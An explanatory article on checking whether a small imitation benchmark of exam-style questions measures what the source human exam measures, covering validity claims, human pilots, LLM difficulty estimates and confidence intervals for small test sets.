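# Validating a small LLM benchmark against the human examinations it imitates

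## What it means for a benchmark to measure what an exam measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score computer systems to compare them. Many benchmarks for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consist of multiple-choice questions, many of which come from examinations for people or copy their style. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025), which argues against this practice, cites the technical reports on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which contain tables of results on exams such as the SAT and the LSAT. The practice is the norm in medicine. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical LLMs from the previous five years and found that 60% of them tested models on public benchmarks of medical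 exam questions.

In an invented example, a small team writes 40 multiple-choice questions in the style of a 100-question university admissions exam, with four options per question, and gives them to 12 models. One model answers 28 correctly, so the team reports a score of 70% and concludes that the model has the skill the admissions exam tests. The admissions exam, which was written for humans, is the source exam. The team's 40 questions are an imitation benchmark, a set of new questions for models in the style of a source exam.

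The team's conclusion may well be true, but a model could also get 28 answers right because it was trained on very similar questions or because it exploits a pattern in how the writers construct their questions.

### Items, constructs, reliability and validity

In testing, an item is a question together with its answer options and its key, the option that counts as correct. The wrong options, called distractors, determine how well a test taker can score without the knowledge being tested. Someone who guessed blindly at all 40 items of the invented benchmark would average 10 right answers. Someone who knew 24 answers and guessed at the other 16 would average 28, the same score as the team's model. If test takers can rule out some distractors by common sense, they need even less knowledge to score 28.

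The exam's designers use its items mainly to learn about a construct, a competence such as mathematical reasoning that nobody can observe directly and that testers infer from answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts this with a person's height, which anyone can measure directly. The items are a sample of the many that could have been used. The American Educational Research Association's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the testing standards the association publishes with two partner bodies, therefore counts random variation in scores from one form of a test to another as error.

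Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur with a fresh set of similar items. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, set out the reasoning. In classical test theory, a taker's true score *T* is the average score that the taker would get over many parallel versions of the test. The observed score *X* differs from it by an error *E*, so that *X* = *T* + *E*. Across a group of takers,

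reliability = Var(*T*) / Var(*X*) = 1 − Var(*E*) / Var(*X*).

Suppose the 12 invented models' scores have a variance of 36 (a standard deviation of 6 items), and 9 of this comes from which items the team happened to write. Reliability is then 27/36, or 0.75.

Despite its name, a "true score" is only a long-run average and need not reflect the construct. If a calculation test also rewards verbal skill, that effect is systematic and recurs in every new version. Lee and Harris class such influences as threats to validity and note that they rarely enter into reliability estimates. The invented team's benchmark could have the same problem. If the team's members tend to make the right option the longest one, a model that picks long options will do well on these 40 items and on the next 40 from the same writers. Its score would be highly repeatable but would show almost nothing about the skill.

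Validity is how far evidence supports a stated interpretation of a test score, so it belongs to the interpretation rather than to the questions. Universities read a high admissions score as a forecast that the applicant will cope with a degree course, and they can check that forecast against later grades. Fauss (2025), in *How Do We Evaluate Large Language Models?*, an article for the testing organisation ETS, observes that a model's score cannot be checked this way, because a model may score highly on the SAT but will never enrol in college. Decades of evidence about applicants do not carry over to models, even when the questions and answer key are identical.

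Psychologists came to this view gradually, according to Alaa and colleagues. In 1955 Cronbach and Meehl distinguished three types of validity: criterion validity (the score predicts some outside outcome), content validity (the items cover the domain) and construct validity (differences in the construct explain differences in scores). In 1989 Messick argued that all three are evidence about one thing, the interpretation of the score, and ETS now designs its tests on that basis. People writing about LLMs still often refer to a benchmark's "construct validity" as though it were a fixed property. The phrase does little harm as long as they say which interpretation it refers to.

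Some of the evidence comes from comparing tests. Convergent evidence is agreement between two tests of the same construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that MATH, FrontierMath, AIME 2024 and MathBench are benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, so models' scores on them should rise and fall together to some degree. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different constructs. If mathematics scores agreed just as closely with scores on a vocabulary test, the agreement among the mathematics tests would have little to do with mathematics. For the invented benchmark, convergent evidence would be a match between the 12 models' scores on the 40 items and on the source exam. Discriminant evidence matters too, because a general factor alone can produce such a match. A general factor is a single dimension that accounts for much of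 the difference between models on most tests.

### Three claims behind one score

Saying that an imitation benchmark "measures what the exam measures" can mean any of three claims, each stronger than the one before.

1. The ranking claim: the benchmark puts models in the order in which the source exam would put them.
2. The level claim: the benchmark gives models the same level of score as the source exam, so that 70% on one means about 70% on the other.
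3. The ability claim: the score reflects in models the ability that the exam measures in people.

Researchers collect convergent evidence for the ranking claim by giving the same models both tests and comparing the two rankings. Reliability also matters, since 40 items may be too few to separate models of similar strength. Difficulty matters less, because an easier test can still rank the models correctly. Sühr and colleagues cite a well-known precedent from image recognition. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2019, models kept their order on the new images although their accuracy changed a great deal. Sühr and colleagues also cite later studies in which the relation between the original and the rebuilt test disappeared or reversed, and they add that rankings are stable only among models with the same training data. LLMs from different companies do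 not meet that condition, so a team has to check the ranking claim with the models it cares about.

The ranking claim can hold while the level claim fails. In the invented example, all 12 models might score ten percentage points lower on the source exam than on the imitation. The rankings would match perfectly, but the reported 70% would correspond to 60% on the real exam. The level claim should be judged by the gap between each model's two scores, measured under the same conditions, and by evidence that the new items are as hard as the old ones. Trials with people provide that evidence most directly. Sühr and colleagues conclude from the image-recognition results that specific accuracy figures are "essentially meaningless". This seems too strong, because if the gap is about the same for every model, a team can estimate it and correct for it. But the team can do this only after running both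 tests, and until then it has no grounds for saying where a model would fall among human candidates.

Even close agreement between the two tests does not establish the ability claim, because both might reward the same thing in models, and that thing might differ from what the exam rewards in people. MedQA is a useful case because its questions come from the United States medical licensing exam itself, so it does not have to imitate the exam. Alaa and colleagues matched each MedQA question to ten hospital notes in which the doctor's plan contained the drug or diagnosis that answered the question, and tested models on both. GPT-4 got 71% of the MedQA questions and 28% of the hospital cases right, while Llama 3 got 54% and 48%. Across the seven models tested, rank on MedQA had almost no relation to rank on the hospital cases. On the cases matched to questions it had answered correctly, GPT-4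 got 29% right, almost the same as its rate across all the hospital cases.

The experiment is small and the models are old. GPT-4 often gave no response to the real notes, which makes its score hard to interpret, and two cases that share a diagnosis need not be equally hard. Even so, this is the right kind of test for the ability claim, because it looks beyond the exam to the work the exam is a proxy for. Other evidence comes from comparing which items models and people get wrong, and from checking measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to its construct in the same way in two groups. Experiments that change the form of the questions but not the knowledge they require also provide evidence.

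### What a human exam can take for granted

Inferring a person's ability from an exam score is usually safe, and exam designers seldom have to defend the inference in full. It rests on facts about people that designers can assume without stating.

One of these is that candidates have not seen the questions. Exam boards keep new papers secret, but LLMs learn from training data that, in Fauss's description, contain virtually the entire internet. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. For 13.8% of them, the top results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They also gave six models 100 further questions, in their original wording and in a version that described the key people or things indirectly.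 Average accuracy was 61.5% on the original wording and 54.5% on the indirect version.

Some of that fall may have nothing to do with memory, because GPT-4o wrote the new versions and indirect wording can make a question harder for anyone. GPT-4o's own accuracy did not fall. *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (2025) even reports that models tended to do worse on questions they had memorised. It seems safest to say that seeing the questions beforehand makes a score hard to interpret, without assuming that it always raises the score.

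New questions, such as the 40 in the invented benchmark, rule out word-for-word recall of the exam. But exams also rely on a second assumption, that candidates have limited memory, and new questions do less to address that. Human candidates practise on past papers too, but a person can remember only so many worked answers, and most people find it easier to learn the method. Nobody can assume the same of a model that has read every published practice paper, and an imitation of a famous exam will closely resemble many of those papers. The worry is older than LLMs. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) recalls that programmers could beat human intelligence tests by working out the abstract form of the tasks for themselves and coding the solution into the program, much as Evans did in the 1960s with ANALOGY.

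Exams also depend on skills that go together in people. An exam of 100 questions can represent a whole subject only if test-takers who do well on the tested parts would also do well on the rest. In Fauss's example, a test of critical thinking may allow for differences in literacy, but it will probably assume that everyone can count and knows the points of the compass. LLMs may show the reverse pattern, reading fluently but lacking some basic skills. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from arithmetic. An exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with. A student who can solve its problems can generally manage larger numbers too, given time, but LLMs have struggled with them, so their success on the exam would not have predicted success with larger numbers.

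Sühr and colleagues conclude from mismatches of this kind that a test score need not keep its meaning outside the human population for which psychologists or exam designers selected and calibrated the items. Nobody would give the SAT to young children, for example, and a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm may display a number, but that number would not be a heart rate. The argument is strongest for personality questionnaires, their main example, because these have no correct answers. Exam questions do, and a model that answers new, hard ones correctly has at least shown that it can answer questions of that sort. Correct answers from a human candidate usually support many further conclusions about that person, but how many of these carry over to a model remains open.

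### What benchmark authors report

Bean and colleagues examined how far developers of LLM benchmarks deal with such questions. Their systematic review, from November 2025, began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dated from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened the titles and abstracts and left 522, and 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445. For each article, the reviewers filled in a detailed form on what the benchmark was for, where its items came from, how it scored answers and what its authors concluded.

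Human exams and other pre-existing sources supplied items for 38.2% of the benchmarks. Elsewhere the review describes this same group as reusing data from earlier benchmarks or human exams, so the figure is best taken as an upper limit on the share that drew on exams. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some 53.4% of the articles gave some evidence that their benchmark measures what it is claimed to measure, and 32.4% included a comparison with human performance.

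These percentages are approximate. Most articles had a single main reviewer. On the 46 that two people coded independently, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two coders gave the same answer on whether the authors had assessed their own benchmark's validity only 54% of the time, so the 53.4% is less reliable than it looks. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Even so, there is little doubt that many authors publish a score with no error bar and no argument for what it means.

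Bean and colleagues prefer new questions to reused ones, partly because old questions are more likely to be in the training data. An imitation benchmark follows that preference, but its new items have not been tried on human candidates as a real exam's have. Bean and colleagues also advise anyone who adapts an existing dataset to document the source, report its known strengths and weaknesses, explain the changes, and compare performance on the new version with performance on the original. This advice applies to imitation too. In the invented example, the team would give its 12 models both the 100-question exam and the 40 imitations, and publish both scores for every model.

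## Comparing the questions: content, difficulty and trials with people

Before running any models, a team can check whether an imitation benchmark's items cover the same topics and skills as the source exam, whether people find them as hard as the exam's own, and whether they separate strong candidates from weak ones. It is best to finish these checks first, because a team that has seen the models' scores may be tempted to drop items that gave surprising results. The remaining items would then partly reflect what the team expected to find.

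### Rebuilding the exam's blueprint

Exam designers work from a blueprint, a table of how many questions each combination of topic and skill should get. If the exam board does not publish one, a team can usually reconstruct it by sorting past questions. Some boards label their released questions, which makes this easier. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, tabulate 1,443 labelled questions from a large reading and writing test for college admission. The labels cover ten skills in four areas, with three levels of difficulty. Of the 205 questions on the meaning of words in context, 116 are easy and 43 are hard. Of the 106 on drawing inferences, 19 are easy and 51 are hard. A team that copied the mix of skills but ignored difficulty could therefore end up with a noticeably easier test. The counts in a question bank may also differ from those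 on an actual exam, so they are worth checking against a few complete exams.

Suppose the exam in the invented example tests quantitative reasoning, and the team sorts its 100 questions into four topics and three skills. To keep the same proportions in 40 items, the team multiplies every count by 0.4. In this blueprint, each arrow points from the count on the source exam to the count in the imitation.

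| Topic | Carrying out a procedure | Solving in several steps | Interpreting a situation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 15 → 6 | 10 → 4 | 10 → 4 | 35 → 14 |
| Functions | 10 → 4 | 10 → 4 | 5 → 2 | 25 → 10 |
| Data and probability | 5 → 2 | 5 → 2 | 15 → 6 | 25 → 10 |
| Geometry | 5 → 2 | 5 → 2 | 5 → 2 | 15 → 6 |
| Total | 35 → 14 | 30 → 12 | 35 → 14 | 100 → 40 |

The writers then fill the cells one by one. Without the table, they would probably favour whatever is easiest to write, such as routine algebra.

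Six of the twelve cells have only two items, so a model can score only 0, 1 or 2 in each. A model that would answer 70% of all such questions correctly has a 49% chance of getting both right and a 9% chance of getting both wrong. A model that would answer only half correctly still has a 25% chance of a perfect score. With 12 models and six such cells, the team has 72 of these scores. Even if every model's true rate were 70%, about six scores would be zero by chance, and each would look like a skill the model lacks.

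A cell with two items also cannot include an easy, a medium and a hard question, and one badly written item spoils half the cell. Adding difficulty to the table as a third dimension would not help, because it would create 36 cells for 40 items. It is more sensible to use the cells as a guide for writing items, balance difficulty across whole rows, and report only the total score. To draw conclusions about geometry, the team needs many more geometry items.

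### Having judges sort the questions blind

An item written for the "several steps" column may need only one. To find such items, the team can draw 40 real questions that fit the same blueprint, mix them with its 40 imitations in a uniform layout, and give them to a few subject teachers who wrote none of them and do not know which are real. Each teacher assigns every item to one of the twelve cells, or to none.

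The real questions provide a baseline, since even experts will not sort perfectly. Suppose the judges put 34 of the 40 real questions in the expected cell but only 24 of the 40 imitations (both figures are invented). The imitations would be less clear examples of their skills, and the writers could use the pattern of misplacements to see what to fix. If the team had to reconstruct the blueprint, the people who reconstructed it should not also sort the questions, because they would only be agreeing with their own earlier decisions.

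Disagreements between judges are useful too. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, had three people independently rate each item in a sample, then meet to discuss the items on which they differed widely. They traced the differences to misread terms, gaps in subject knowledge, cultural differences and possibly fatigue. Rating 50 items on a single scale usually took 30 to 60 minutes, so sorting 80 items is manageable for a small team.

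### Why resemblance is weak evidence

Items that cover the right content and read like the originals can still produce quite different results when people or models answer them. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026) describes a large experiment from February 2026 that illustrates this. The experiment started with 1,071 multiple-choice questions from the official bank for the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college admissions test. For each question, software found a matching passage in an open textbook. Two small models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then each wrote a new question based on the passage and the original's topic, skill, difficulty and type of thinking.

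The same two models also judged about 1,000 questions from each source, scoring them from 1 to 5 on 24 criteria with the source hidden. Both gave the generated questions higher average scores than the real ones. The last column below leaves out two criteria, for a reason explained in the next paragraph.

| Questions | GPT judge | Gemini judge | Gemini judge, 22 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real SAT | 4.64 | 4.80 | 4.85 |
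| Written by Gemini | 4.68 | 4.89 | 4.89 |
| Written by GPT | 4.66 | 4.82 | 4.82 |

Some SAT questions lost their graphs or tables when software converted them to text. The Gemini judge apparently treated references to the missing figures as invented content, and marked the real questions down for unsupported claims and for poor fit with the textbook passage. Without those two criteria, the real questions score higher than the ones GPT wrote. Scores also depend more on the judge than on the source of the question. The two judges differ by 0.16 points on the real SAT questions, while the largest gap between real and generated questions is 0.09.

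The separate criteria are more informative than the averages. Grammar scored at least 4.90 everywhere. Skill depth, which is whether a question tests understanding and not just a familiar pattern, was among the lowest-scoring criteria for every source, with scores from 3.22 to 3.37 under the GPT judge. Both judges preferred the real SAT questions on whether a question tests the skill on its label, the property that blind sorting checks. An equivalence test, which required all the differences on a criterion to be smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation, found 9 to 12 of the 24 criteria equivalent, depending on the judge and the method of comparison.

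No human expert rated the questions and no student answered them. An AI system also wrote the list of criteria, which may favour qualities that models are good at noticing. Human reviewers would be an improvement, but they too would judge only what is on the page. A question rated 4.9 for clarity could still be one that every candidate answers correctly, which would make it useless for ranking them.

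### Trying both sets on people

Exam boards get direct evidence from field-testing, in which they add new items to a live test and see how candidates do. According to Wang and colleagues, reviewing the results and deciding which items to accept, revise or reject can take several months or even a year. A small team cannot field-test items this way, but it can run a pilot in which the same people answer both real and imitation items. The makers of GSM1k, which imitates a popular set of school mathematics problems, took a broadly similar approach when they compared human solve rates.

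In the invented example, the team could split its 80 items into two booklets, each with 20 real items and 20 imitations in mixed order, and give each booklet to 100 people. Every item then gets 100 answers. For an item that 60% of people get right, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, which is too wide to judge that item's difficulty with much precision. The averages are far more precise because each set gets 4,000 answers, so the pilot can estimate the average gap between these two sets of items to within about two points. If people got 62% of the real items right and 71% of the imitations (again invented), the imitation would be too easy for the level claim to hold.

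Because the same people answer both sets, the gap cannot come from one group being more able than the other. The choice of people still matters because, as Wang and colleagues stress, difficulty depends on the ability of the people who answer as well as on the text. If the volunteers are all graduate students in mathematics, they may get nearly everything right in both sets, which would hide a real difference in difficulty. Volunteers who have prepared for the exam may have seen the real questions before, which would make those look easier than they are. The team should ask volunteers about this and, if possible, use a less familiar past paper.

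A pilot also gives each item's discrimination, which is how well it separates stronger from weaker candidates. The usual measure is the correlation between getting the item right and the total score, often with that item left out of the total. Suppose 80% of the stronger half of candidates answer one item correctly and 30% of the weaker half do, while on another item both halves get 55%. The two items are equally hard overall, but the second doesn't help rank the candidates. Its wording may be confusing, or candidates may be able to reach the answer without using the skill being tested. If the imitations discriminate less well than the real items in the same pilot, they probably measure something else, or the same thing with more noise.

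### Whether models can stand in for the pilot

Recruiting 200 people costs more than asking a model how hard each question is. Four studies from 2026 tested whether models can judge difficulty, using questions for which they had human candidates' results.

Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, took 1,031 questions from the 2017 to 2022 papers of ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, which millions of students take each year. Its official difficulty values come from item response theory (IRT), a family of models that give the chance of a right answer from the taker's ability and the item's properties. In the version ENEM uses, a candidate of ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

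*P*(θ) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and *c* is the chance that a very weak candidate answers the item correctly, for instance by guessing. Brant and colleagues converted *b* to a scale from 1 to 10 and asked ten models to estimate it, using up to eight prompt styles.

With each model's best prompt, the rank correlation between estimated and official difficulty ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Every model also underestimated how difficult the questions were. Most were off by about one point on average, GPT-4o by about 1.8 and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, by about three. Giving every question the average difficulty produced smaller errors than any model did. The models were at a disadvantage because they received the questions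 in English translation, with written descriptions in place of the figures that 38% of the questions had. But they also underestimated the difficulty of questions without figures.

Models did better on the 1,443 reading and writing items, of which Wang and colleagues kept 217 for the final test. The models had to label each item as easy, medium or hard. GPT-4.1 did best among the general-purpose models, with a rank correlation of 0.600 and 62% of labels correct. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model trained on labelled items from the same exam, reached a correlation of 0.632. The correlation for GPT-4.1 may somewhat overstate its performance, because it is the best result from many combinations of settings. With the default setting for randomness, the same model reached 0.503.

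Stronger models were not better at judging difficulty. In its default setting, GPT-5 labelled none of the hard items as hard and called 57% of them easy. GPT-5.4 recognised fewer than one hard item in twenty. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is a "curse of knowledge", in which an expert forgets what beginners find difficult. Telling GPT-5 to answer as a weak student helped, but the model still missed most of the hard items.

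Discrimination seems even harder to estimate. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used 793 English reading items from Cambridge exams, each with a discrimination value from trials with students. They asked 42 models to estimate these values, using four prompts per model. Among items for students at the same level of English, the median correlation with the trial values was 0.012, and the highest among the 168 combinations of model and prompt was 0.172. They got a slightly higher correlation, 0.231, by having the models answer the items, treating each model as a student, and calculating discrimination from the right and wrong answers. They consider this correlation too weak to replace trials with people.

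Telling a model to act as a weak, average or strong student did little to improve this. Only 8 of the 42 models scored lowest in the weak role and highest in the strong one, and average accuracy differed by about half a percentage point between those two roles. Most of the useful signal came from differences between models.

In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) used 667 questions from the United States medical licensing exam and 528 from PANCE, the certifying exam for physician assistants. Question writers for such exams follow rules against long-winded questions, misleading details and give-away wording. These rules improve the questions but also remove surface features that a program might use to guess their difficulty.

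Xiong and colleagues showed six models pairs of questions, each pair in both orders, and asked which question would be harder for candidates. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that can also rate chess players from their games, turned the answers into a score for each question. These scores followed real difficulty more closely than the models' direct ratings did for all six models on the licensing exam and five of the six on PANCE. Thirteen models also answered the questions, and their uncertainty was used as another indicator of difficulty. The best combinations of these measures reached rank correlations with real difficulty of 0.447 on 201 test questions from the licensing exam and 0.494 on 158 from PANCE. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger commercial model, reached almost the same figures (0.443 and 0.488) by rating each question once.

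A correlation of 0.45 is useful for sorting draft questions, but it leaves most of the variation in difficulty unexplained. A team validating an imitation benchmark also mainly needs the average gap in difficulty between its items and the real ones. A model's tendency to underestimate may not cancel out when the two sets are compared, because the real questions may be in the model's training data or the same model may have written the new ones. Brant and colleagues found that adding a constant to a model's estimates removes much of the error, but finding the right constant requires items of known difficulty. Official values for the real exam could supply the constant for the real questions, but the team does not know whether the same constant suits the imitations.

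Models can still save human effort. Brant and colleagues recommend using them to screen items before a limited pilot with people. In the invented example, a model could compare each new item with real ones from the same cell of the blueprint. Xiong and colleagues found that with 10 to 15 comparisons per item, most models reached about 95% of the accuracy they reached with 40, so 80 items need about 500 pairs. The team could then rewrite the items that look too easy and pilot the rest.

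### Rating questions by the abilities they demand

Two sets of questions can be equally hard for different reasons, such as when one needs long chains of reasoning and the other needs obscure facts. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rating scales that can be used to look for such differences. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and comprehension, areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences, and how long and how unusual a task is. Each runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. A separate measure is of how much a question's format, such as a short list of options, makes the answer easy to guess.

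The method describes models on the same scales as test items and compares the two profiles. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025, preprint) gives an example with four abilities. A model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because it has only level 2 of the second ability and the item demands level 4, and its surplus in the third ability does not make up for the gap.

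Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check whether benchmarks measure what their makers say they do. They call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its items' demands on that ability average at least 2, with a standard deviation of at least 1. They call it specific if the average demand is below 2 for everything it is not meant to measure. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both. A set of SAT questions meant to measure critical thinking and problem-solving met the sensitivity condition only for how unusual the items were. Questions from the LSAT, the American law school admissions test, met it for everyday knowledge and social science but not for reasoning. A set from the GRE and GMAT, two graduate admissions exams, had low demands throughout.

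These results do not show that the exams fail with human applicants. The researchers adopted a rule of thumb that roughly one person in ten could answer a question at level 2, and one in a hundred at level 3. On this scale, a standard deviation of 1 requires a very wide range of difficulty. An admissions exam has to make fine distinctions within a much narrower group, and whole-number levels will mostly miss them.

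Comparing the two sets of ratings directly makes more sense for an imitation benchmark. In the invented example, the real exam might average 2.6 on quantitative reasoning and the imitation 1.9, while the imitation averages higher on knowledge of science because its writers liked physics settings. Neither difference would show up in the blueprint, and the team could correct both before running any models.

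There is decent evidence that the ratings are meaningful. On samples of 50 items per scale, GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus of human raters averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider values above 0.7 good. The five raters were among the paper's authors, so outsiders might agree less. The ratings also helped to predict which items a model would get right. Given one item that a model answered correctly and one that it failed, the predictions identified the correctly answered item about 84% of the time on familiar kinds of item and 75% on benchmarks left out of the training, compared with 50% by chance.

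The ratings cannot measure how difficult an item is for actual candidates. Zhou and colleagues set the levels by judgement and did not calibrate them on people. The scales also cover only text, so they would be of little use for a geometry question that depends on a diagram. GPT-4o, which produced the ratings, was also one of the models that most underestimated the difficulty of the ENEM questions, although it did not have such detailed scales for that task. A question rated high for reasoning may not require a model to reason, because weak distractors can give the answer away.

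## How precisely a small question set can score a model

Even if the hypothetical team's 40 items match the source exam in content and difficulty, the model's score of 70% is only an estimate of its average on all the items the team could have written. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for how far off such an estimate is likely to be.

### The margin of error on one score

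Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model would get a proportion *p* of all possible items right, its average score per item is *p*. A single item's score differs from this average by 1 − *p* with probability *p*, and by *p* with probability 1 − *p*, so its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent items divides the variance by *n*. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and *p*:

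SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The team does not know *p*, so it uses the observed 0.70 and gets a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30/40) = 0.072, or 7.2 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, averages over many items roughly follow a normal distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 70% ± 14 points, or 56% to 84%. With 400 items and the same score, the margin would be about 4.5 points. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many items.

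Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, argue that this method is unsafe for small benchmarks. One problem is that the standard error depends on the observed score. If a model gets all 40 items right, its margin of error is zero, as though it could never make a mistake. If it gets 37, 38 or 39 right, the interval extends past 100%. Bowyer and colleagues show both faults in real results from a 15-question mathematics competition and a 20-question test of tool use.

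The Wilson interval avoids these faults by working backwards. For each possible value of *p*, it takes the standard error that this value implies, and keeps the value if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. With *s* for the observed score and *z* = 1.96, the limits are

(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

A simple Bayesian interval is based on the assumption that, before any answers are seen, every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After 28 right and 12 wrong answers, the updated distribution is Beta(29, 13), in which each parameter is one more than the matching count. The interval is the middle 95% of this distribution. The table shows the results of the three methods for some invented scores.

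| Right answers out of 40 | Normal | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 56% to 84% | 55% to 82% | 54% to 82% |
| 39 | 93% to 102% | 87% to 100% | 87% to 99% |
| 40 | 100% to 100% | 91% to 100% | 91% to 100% |

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95%. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers, also fell short of 95%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

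The simulation drew true accuracies evenly from 0 to 100%, as the Bayesian method assumes, so many of the simulated models were near the extremes. For a score like 28 out of 40, the choice of method hardly matters. But the team cannot know beforehand which models will come close to 100%, and the Wilson interval is just as easy to compute, so it makes sense to use it throughout.

All these intervals estimate how a model would score on more items from the same writers. They do not account for any difference in difficulty between those items and the source exam's.

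### Correcting for guessing

On four-option items, a model that knows a proportion *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. Solving for *k* gives

*k* = (score − 0.25) / 0.75,

so a score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60. This matches the earlier example of a test taker who knows 24 answers and guesses at 16. Such a test taker gets four of the guesses right on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so luck in guessing typically moves the score by about four points.

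The correction doesn't change the order of the models, but it widens the interval as it rescales the score, from 55–82% to 39–76%. It is most useful when two tests have different numbers of options. If the source exam had five options per question, a score of 70% would be corrected to (0.70 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.625, which would indicate slightly more knowledge than 70% on the imitation.

The correction for guessing is weak because it assumes that the model guesses blindly. If the model can always rule out two distractors, it guesses right half the time, and a raw score of 70% corresponds to a corrected score of only 0.40. Reports should therefore give the raw score first, with the corrected score beside it and the assumption stated.

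### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose a second model gets 24 items right, against 28 for the first. If the two scores were independent, their variances would add, and the 10-point gap would have a margin of error of ±21 points. But both models answered the same questions, and an item that is hard for one is often hard for the other. A paired comparison accounts for this by using the difference between the models' results on each item.

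Suppose both models are right on 22 items and both are wrong on 10, while only the first is right on 6 and only the second on 2. The margin on the gap shrinks to about 14 points, which is still more than the gap itself. With so few items, the exact version of McNemar's test is safer than this approximation. It uses only the eight items on which the models differ. If the models were equally good, each of these items would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 would occur 29% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that the first model is better.

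By the same arithmetic, a model must win by at least six items, or 15 points, on any 40-item benchmark to pass the usual 5% threshold. Under the coin-toss assumption, the probability that all disagreements favour one model is 6% with five disagreements and 3% with six. If the weaker model is the only one to answer two items correctly, the stronger must be the only one to answer at least ten others correctly.

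A result short of the threshold does not show that two models are equal. *VeriContest* (2026), a programming benchmark with 1,006 problems, detected no difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at proving programs correct, but still cautions that this does not make them equivalent.

The risk of finding a difference where none exists grows with the number of comparisons. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still find about three differences on average. Arawjo recommends adjusting for the number of comparisons and grouping models into bands when the data cannot separate them.

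A team can also work out beforehand how many items it needs. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a true gap *δ*, Miller's formula is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *δ*²,

where *V* is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on an item. With *V* = 1/9, detecting a gap of three points takes about 969 items. The assumptions that Miller states for this example actually give *V* = 1/12, or about 730 items, but either number is far above 40. With 40 items and *V* = 1/12, the smallest gap the team could reliably detect is about 13 points, and only if chance played no part in the models' answers.

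### Repeated runs

LLMs usually pick their words partly at random, so a model may answer an item correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The variances of the two add up to the total variance. Averaging scores over several runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

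Miller considers a case where a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. The choice of items then contributes a variance of 1/12 per item, and the randomness of answers contributes 1/6. A second run cuts the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. For 40 items, the standard error falls from 7.9 points to 4.6 at best. If two such models are compared and the variance from the choice of items, *V*, is again 1/12, ten runs would reduce the smallest reliably detectable gap from about 29 points to 15.

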